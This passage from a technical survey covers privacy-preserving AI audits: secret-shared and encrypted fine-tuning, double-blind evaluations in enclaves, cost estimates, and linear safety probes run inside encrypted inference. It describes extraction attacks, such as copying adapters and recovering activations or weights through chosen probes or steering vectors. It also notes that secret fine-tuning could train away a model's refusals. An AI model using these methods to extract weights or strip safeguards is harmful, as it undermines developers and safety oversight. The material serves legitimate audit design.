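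VeilTune uses a popular truncation shortcut that occasionally produces a huge error. One such error can ruin a training run, because Adam carries it forward in its running averages. Xie and colleagues noticed that a failure typically produces gradients of around ten million, while normal ones are about one or smaller. The parties therefore check on shares whether any gradient exceeds 10 and, if so, multiply the whole update by a hidden zero. This discarded about 10% of the steps on SST-2 and half of those on Yelp. Without the check, accuracy on RTE, a task with two possible answers, fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing. The check does not address Gupta and colleagues' warning that such truncation can be insecure.

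RoBERTa's weights are public, so the data owner runs the first 16 layers without protection. If the weights were secret, all 24 layers would have to run on shares. This would roughly triple the work in the forward pass and bring the SST-2 run to about six hours, not counting the extra work of multiplying by secret weights. VeilTune also gives the finished adapter to the model's owner. In an audit, the developer could query a model with that adapter to find out what the auditor had trained it on, so the parties should keep the adapter as shares.

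*SecP-Tuning* (2025) hides the weights as well as the data, which makes it a closer match for an audit. Two servers that must not collude hold shares of the model. The data owner uses prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input instead of an adapter. A search algorithm generates 20 versions of the prompt, the servers run the model with each, and the data owner uses the scores to choose the next 20. This needs no gradients or backward pass, and the data owner keeps the finished prompt.

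The drawback is the number of forward passes. Xie and colleagues report that the search runs for up to 400 rounds and tests up to 8,000 versions of the prompt, each on a batch of examples. The SST-2 run took 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB, compared with 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB for full fine-tuning on shares. Accuracy was 88.1% on SST-2 but only 53.0% on RTE. *SecP-Tuning* also replaces softmax attention with an approximation, so it changes the model under test.

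*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024) proposes a scheme in which the server holds the model and the adapter. The data owner sends encrypted examples, decrypts the model's predictions and returns the loss. But the loss alone does not determine the gradient, which also depends on activations encrypted under the data owner's key. Unless the data owner decrypts more, the updated adapter will be encrypted too. The study uses BERT-Tiny, and its main goal is to reduce mobile devices' energy use, so it offers little guidance on training a large model.

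Xie and colleagues found that the values these systems reveal can be enough to copy an adapter. With the internal vectors from one batch of 32 examples, they built a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of SST-2 test inputs. With scores alone, agreement was about 94%. Much of this agreement is possible without the attack, because a model that the data owner trained without the protocol already agreed up to 92% of the time on the easier tasks. On RTE, however, the copies agreed on at least 83% of inputs, compared with at most 72% without the attack. In an audit, the adapter comes from the auditor's own data, so the greater concern for the developer is what the same values reveal about the frozen weights.

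| System | Frozen weights | Training data | Adapter or prompt | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Felid | Server, unencrypted | Client; server has an encrypted copy | Server, encrypted under the client's key | Server, encrypted under the client's key |
| Frery and colleagues | Public | Data owner | Data owner | Data owner; server sees only encrypted values |
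| PrivTuner | Server | Data owner; server has an encrypted copy | Server | Server, with the loss supplied by the data owner |
| VeilTune | Public | Data owner; both parties have shares | Shares, then the model's owner | Shares |
| *SecP-Tuning* | Two servers, as shares | Data owner; servers have shares | Data owner | None |

### An estimate for Llama-3-8B

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 examples of 128 tokens and trains on each three times. TurboFHE takes 25.3 seconds for a forward pass of that length on eight H100s, so 3,000 forward passes would take 21 hours. If each backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the whole run would take about 63 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from inference and untested, since nobody appears to have trained an adapter for a model of this size under encryption.

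The backward pass may take less time than that. *SecP-Tuning* reports that in full fine-tuning on shares, the backward pass and the optimiser take 73% of the running time, or 2.7 times as long as the forward pass. Adapters reduce this share. In Felid, the backward pass took about 0.7 times as long as the forward pass, which would shorten the 63 hours to about 36. The auditor could also save time by having each GPU process a separate example, since TurboFHE loses about half its efficiency when eight GPUs work on the same example. The run would then take about 30 hours, even if the backward pass took twice as long as the forward pass.

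These figures all leave out the products with encrypted adapters. They hold only if the machines can store the activations, which take up to 200 GB per example, and if someone writes training code as efficient as TurboFHE's inference code. Scaling up from Felid gives a much longer time. Llama-3-8B has roughly 85 times as many activations and 500 times as many weights in its layers as Felid's two-layer model. If bootstrapping time scales with the number of activations and matrix-product time with the number of weights, one example would take about 2.6 hours on an H200. Training on 3,000 examples would then take about six weeks on eight H200s.

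### Who can query the tuned model

After a fine-tuning run hosted by the developer, the adapter stays on the developer's server, encrypted under the auditor's key. The auditor sends the tuned model encrypted questions, as it would the original model. Only the auditor can read the answers, but it needs the developer's help for every question.

Engineers normally add $BA$ to $W$ after training so that the adapter adds no time to a query. The developer cannot do this here because the sum would be a full-size encrypted matrix, so each query must compute the adapter products separately. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, a query took 26.5 seconds, a little under half the time for a training example.

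The auditor could decrypt the adapter and keep it for a later audit of the same model. An adapter with 3.4 million numbers can reveal only a tiny part of Llama-3-8B's weights, and it does not work without the model. If the parties trained on shares instead, the operators would hold the adapter and have to agree to each query. With prompt tuning, the auditor keeps the finished prompt and sends it, encrypted or as shares, with each question.

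In all these cases the developer takes on a new risk, because the auditor's secret examples might train away the model's refusals and the developer would not see what the auditor asked afterwards. The developer should therefore agree with the auditor in advance on a maximum number of queries, and delete any encrypted adapter when the audit ends.

### Feasibility by model size

| Model size | Shown | Estimated for 3,000 examples | Unknown |
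|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Five encrypted steps, with a protocol that would expose secret weights | About 8 hours on eight H100s | Accuracy after a full run with both weights and data hidden |
| 8 billion | Encrypted forward passes only | 30 to 63 hours with code as fast as TurboFHE; about six weeks at Felid's efficiency | Memory use, and whether errors build up over many updates |
| Frontier | No private training; the largest model in Das and colleagues' survey of private inference has 13 billion weights | About four months for a 405-billion-weight model on eight H100s, if they had enough memory | Whether any current method works at this size |

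*SecP-Tuning* shows that private fine-tuning is feasible today for models with a few hundred million weights, if the auditor accepts prompt tuning and altered attention and trusts two servers not to collude. At one billion weights, it is probably feasible with existing methods, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it with both the weights and the data hidden. At eight billion, it is plausible, but an auditor would be commissioning research with no assurance that training would succeed.

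Private fine-tuning is not currently feasible at frontier scale. A developer could reduce computing time by dividing each batch among many more than eight GPUs, so time may not be the main obstacle. But the encoded weights of a 405-billion-weight model would take up about 50 TB, and every group of GPUs would need fast access to them. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, so the parties would have to hide which experts each training example used in both the forward and backward passes.

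## Which audits are within reach

Several teams have run trial audits that hide both the model and the test. The cryptographic trials used public test data and models far smaller than today's largest. A trial with a company's commercial model used an enclave.

### Three trials

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) is a library that checks on secret shares whether a classifier treats two groups of people differently. The company enters its weights, and the investigator enters the test cases, the correct labels and each person's group. The computing parties classify every case and count the errors. To count correct positive results in one group, for example, they multiply the shared bits for the correct label, the prediction and the group in each case. Only the investigator learns the final rates.

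The largest model in the trial had 1.48 million weights and recognised emotions in images. The team played every role itself and used 56 images from a public dataset. These times include preprocessing:

| | Semi-honest parties | Malicious parties |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators, at most one dishonest | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Two parties | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |

In the slowest run, classifying the images took all but four minutes, so the fairness test itself adds little time. Protection against malicious parties made the audit about seven times slower in both arrangements. Tags alone would suggest only a doubling, but the semi-honest and malicious versions also use different protocols.

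*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of running Llama-2-7B on LAMBADA, a set of 5,153 passages whose last word the model has to predict. An ordinary H100 took 0.053 seconds per passage, and an H100 in its confidential mode took 0.054. SIGMA, running between two H100 machines, took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as the ordinary H100. At that speed, the full test would take 17.6 hours and generate 199 TB of traffic.

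Those 12.3 seconds almost certainly leave out the time spent on SIGMA's single-use keys. A 100-token passage needs about 200 GB of keys, which would take over a minute to send on the experiment's 24-gigabit-per-second link. Sending the keys for the whole test would add about four days. The model and the passages were public, so the experiment tested speed without protecting any secrets. In a real audit, SIGMA would hide the weights and the passages but not the architecture, whereas an enclave can hide all three.

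A developer that fails a secret test may complain that the questions were bad. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the test's owner commit to every question and that a third party then inspect 100 of them, picked at random. If more than 5% of the questions were bad, the chance that all 100 would pass inspection is less than 0.6%. The owner would then have to prove that it used the same questions in the test.

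The highest-stakes trial took place at Google, which announced it in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

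An enclave on Google Cloud, with a single H100, provided the confidentiality. OpenMined's software ran only code that both sides had approved. A party could redact parts of its code if those parts called only functions from an agreed list. The listed functions, such as adding two arrays, cannot send data out. Google's inference code relied on too many proprietary functions for this to work fully, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's certificate. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google in several roles, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge and plan to revisit.

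The figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from Nvidia, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

No frontier model appears to have been audited using multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption alone. The Google pilot's participants describe it as the first test, with any technology, to hide both a proprietary frontier-class model and a private benchmark.

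### Pricing a question-and-answer audit

A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 128 tokens long, would take seven hours at the 25.3 seconds per question that You et al. report for Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. If each GPU worked on its own question, at 94.5 seconds each, the test would take 3.3 hours, provided the machine had enough memory. Either version would cost less than $200 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the seven-hour test would take about 15 days for a 405-billion-weight model, again provided the GPUs had enough memory.

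Written answers are far more demanding. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to half a million tokens, and published speeds for models with seven or eight billion weights differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Time per token | Where it comes from | One answer after another | Hardware to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Park and colleagues, slides | 6 days | 8 RTX 5090s |
| 33 s | Park and colleagues, paper | 6 months | About 220 RTX 4090s |
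| 97 s | *Cachemir* | 1.5 years | About 80 A100s |
| 164 s | PUMA | 2.6 years | About 410 servers |
| 478 s | BumbleBee, published figure | 7.6 years | About 790 machines |
| 832 s | BumbleBee, as listed by Das and colleagues | 13 years | About 1,400 machines |

In the first two rows, all but the last 128 prompt tokens are readable. Cachemir's time is a sum of module timings. The PUMA and BumbleBee times are for eight-token prompts on fast local networks. BumbleBee's time is for the first token of an answer, so later tokens may take less time.

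The answers do not depend on one another, so the auditor can divide them among as many machines as are available. With a separate set of machines for each answer, the whole test would take about eight minutes at 1 second per token, 23 hours at 164 seconds and nearly five days at 832 seconds. The total computing stays the same. At $3 per GPU-hour, the test would cost about $3,300 at the speed on the slides and $40,000 at Cachemir's speed, which a well-funded auditor could afford if the test were important.

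Adding machines does not reduce traffic either. PUMA would send about a petabyte for these answers, so finishing in a week would require an average of 14 gigabits per second between the operators.

Batching, or processing many queries together, could make encrypted audits more efficient. Gentry points out in *Encrypted LLM Inference with Batching Across Users* that it makes ordinary services orders of magnitude more efficient. An auditor could batch encrypted queries more easily than a cloud company, because all the auditor's questions can use one key, while the company's customers would each want their own.

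### Long agent tasks

An agent repeatedly writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the developer-hosted arrangement, the auditor could decrypt each command, run it on its own machines and send back the encrypted result. The developer would never see the files or websites involved, though it could learn something from the length and timing of each step.

If a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 at each step of a 100-step task, writing would take about eight hours and reading another three at the slides' speeds. But those speeds are for a short encrypted context, and this task would build up 130,000 tokens. With Cachemir's layout, the encrypted cache alone would take up more than 2 TB.

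Yu and colleagues report GPU times of 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the context length, which goes up to about 8,000 tokens. At the slowest rate, generating the 30,000 tokens would take almost five months. More machines would let the auditor run other tasks at the same time, but they would not speed up a single task, because each step has to wait for the one before it. For now, testing an agent on long secret tasks requires an enclave or access to the weights.

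### Running a probe inside the protocol

Some audits look at the model's activations as well as its answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, such as whether the model treats a request as harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the products. If the activations are $(0.5,-1,2)$ and the probe is $(2,1,0.5)$, the score is

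$$2\cdot 0.5+1\cdot(-1)+0.5\cdot 2=1,$$

and the auditor might flag any score above 0.8.

A linear probe is easy to add to an encrypted run. For a vector of 4,096 activations, CKKS needs one multiplication and 12 rotations, each followed by an addition. This is negligible compared with the 5,890 bootstraps that Jayashankar and colleagues need for one 128-token prompt. The auditor can encrypt the probe too, so the developer does not learn what it is meant to detect. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a similar division of work for safety checks on agents. The server computes an encrypted linear score, and the key holder decrypts it and compares it with the threshold, which avoids a comparison under encryption. With secret sharing, the parties could also compute the comparison together and reveal only a yes or no.

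Revealing the activations would give away far more than revealing only the scores. One layer's activations for 1,000 questions of 128 tokens contain about 8.4 billion bits, compared with 16,000 bits for 1,000 scores. The auditor could use a whole layer's inputs and outputs to train a replacement for that layer, then do the same for the next. If it could see the inputs and outputs of a single matrix product, it could solve for the weights directly.

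The developer also needs to limit the scores an auditor can obtain. The probe $(1,0,0)$ returns the first activation and $(0,1,0)$ returns the second, so an auditor that could try 4,096 probes on the same token would recover the whole vector. The developer cannot spot such probes if they are encrypted, but it could require the auditor to commit to one probe for the whole audit and check that every run uses it.

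The auditor also needs a probe. One simple method is to use the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. This requires only additions and multiplication by public constants, so the parties can build the probe inside the protocol without revealing it. With 200 examples, the forward passes would take about 1.4 hours at the speed reported by You and colleagues.

Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to see how the answer changes, takes just as little work. It is riskier for the developer because a cheating auditor could use it to read columns of the final weight matrix from the scores, so the developer would have to restrict both the vectors and the output.

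Open-ended research on a model's internals is poorly suited to these methods, because researchers often have to look at many activations before they know what to test. Enclaves make such work practical at a much larger scale. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, captured activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode made the run about a third slower, mostly because the capture tool forces the processor to send the GPU many separate instructions over an encrypted link. The post is on the website of Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. An enclave doesn't make activations safe to release, so Pour Demain's design also restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

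### Enclaves now, or no trusted hardware

Andreoletti and colleagues recommend using enclaves today, then designs that use some cryptography to reduce trust in hardware, and eventually fully homomorphic encryption. The case for starting with enclaves is strong because they work on models far beyond what cryptography can handle, and even an enclave with known weaknesses protects the audit questions better than an ordinary query interface. An enclave can also check a commitment to the weights quickly, because it can hash them like any other file.

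Others don't want to trust a chip at all. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (2020) argues for multi-party computation because the computation can be public and open to audit, and it needs no secure hardware or escrow service. Pentyala and colleagues add that an audit, unlike speech recognition, usually doesn't need an immediate result. A fairness audit can run overnight, so the parties can use the strictest protection even if it is slow. This argument holds for putting 1,000 multiple-choice questions to an eight-billion-weight model, but it is much less persuasive for a test that would take years.

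The objection to hardware is strongest when the developer also runs the cloud. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the Google pilot, the company under test owned the cloud provider. In other audits, the developer might be one of the chip maker's biggest customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could guarantee to both parties that an evaluation reveals only its result, but both would still have to trust whoever designed and built the hardware.

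Whether an enclave is secure enough depends on what a leak would do. If the auditor is mainly worried that the developer will train on its benchmark, an enclave is probably good enough, because the auditor can write new questions after a leak. If the questions contain classified information or unpublished details about a pathogen, nobody can undo a leak, and the auditor may reasonably prefer encryption even if it can then ask only short questions of a small model. A developer that hosts the test itself has little reason to insist on cryptography for its own protection.

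### Mixed designs

An auditor could encrypt only the sensitive questions and run the rest in an enclave. If 50 of its 1,000 multiple-choice questions are sensitive, those 50 would take about 21 minutes on Llama-3-8B at You et al.'s speed, or about 18 hours on a 405-billion-weight model by the same scaling as before. The auditor should also run some ordinary questions both under encryption and in the enclave, as decoys, and compare the answers.

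An auditor could also screen the large model by testing a smaller one that the developer has distilled from it, which takes a fraction of the computation. If the small model can answer the pathogen questions, the large one very likely can too. If the small model fails, the auditor learns very little and cannot clear the large one, because dangerous knowledge may be among the first things a model loses in distillation.

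A single run can also combine encryption with an enclave. In Bifrost (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an untrusted GPU does part of the work on encrypted numbers. An enclave in the main processor computes the non-linear functions and refreshes the ciphertexts, which replaces bootstrapping. The reported time to the first token fell by a factor of 15 to 53 on a model with 0.6 billion weights. For Llama-3-8B, the time is only projected, at 283 seconds. That is no better than what You and colleagues measured with encryption alone, though the hardware and prompts may differ. The parties must also trust the processor's maker. Bifrost makes most sense where the available GPUs have no confidential mode or the auditor distrusts it.

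A more cautious design would run a secret-sharing protocol between enclaves from different chip makers, each in a different organisation's building. In a two-party protocol, someone who broke into one enclave would get only random-looking shares, and two colluding operators would each have to break into their own enclave first. The test would be as slow as any other test run on secret shares, so the design would suit a short test of a small model whose developer worries more about theft than delay.
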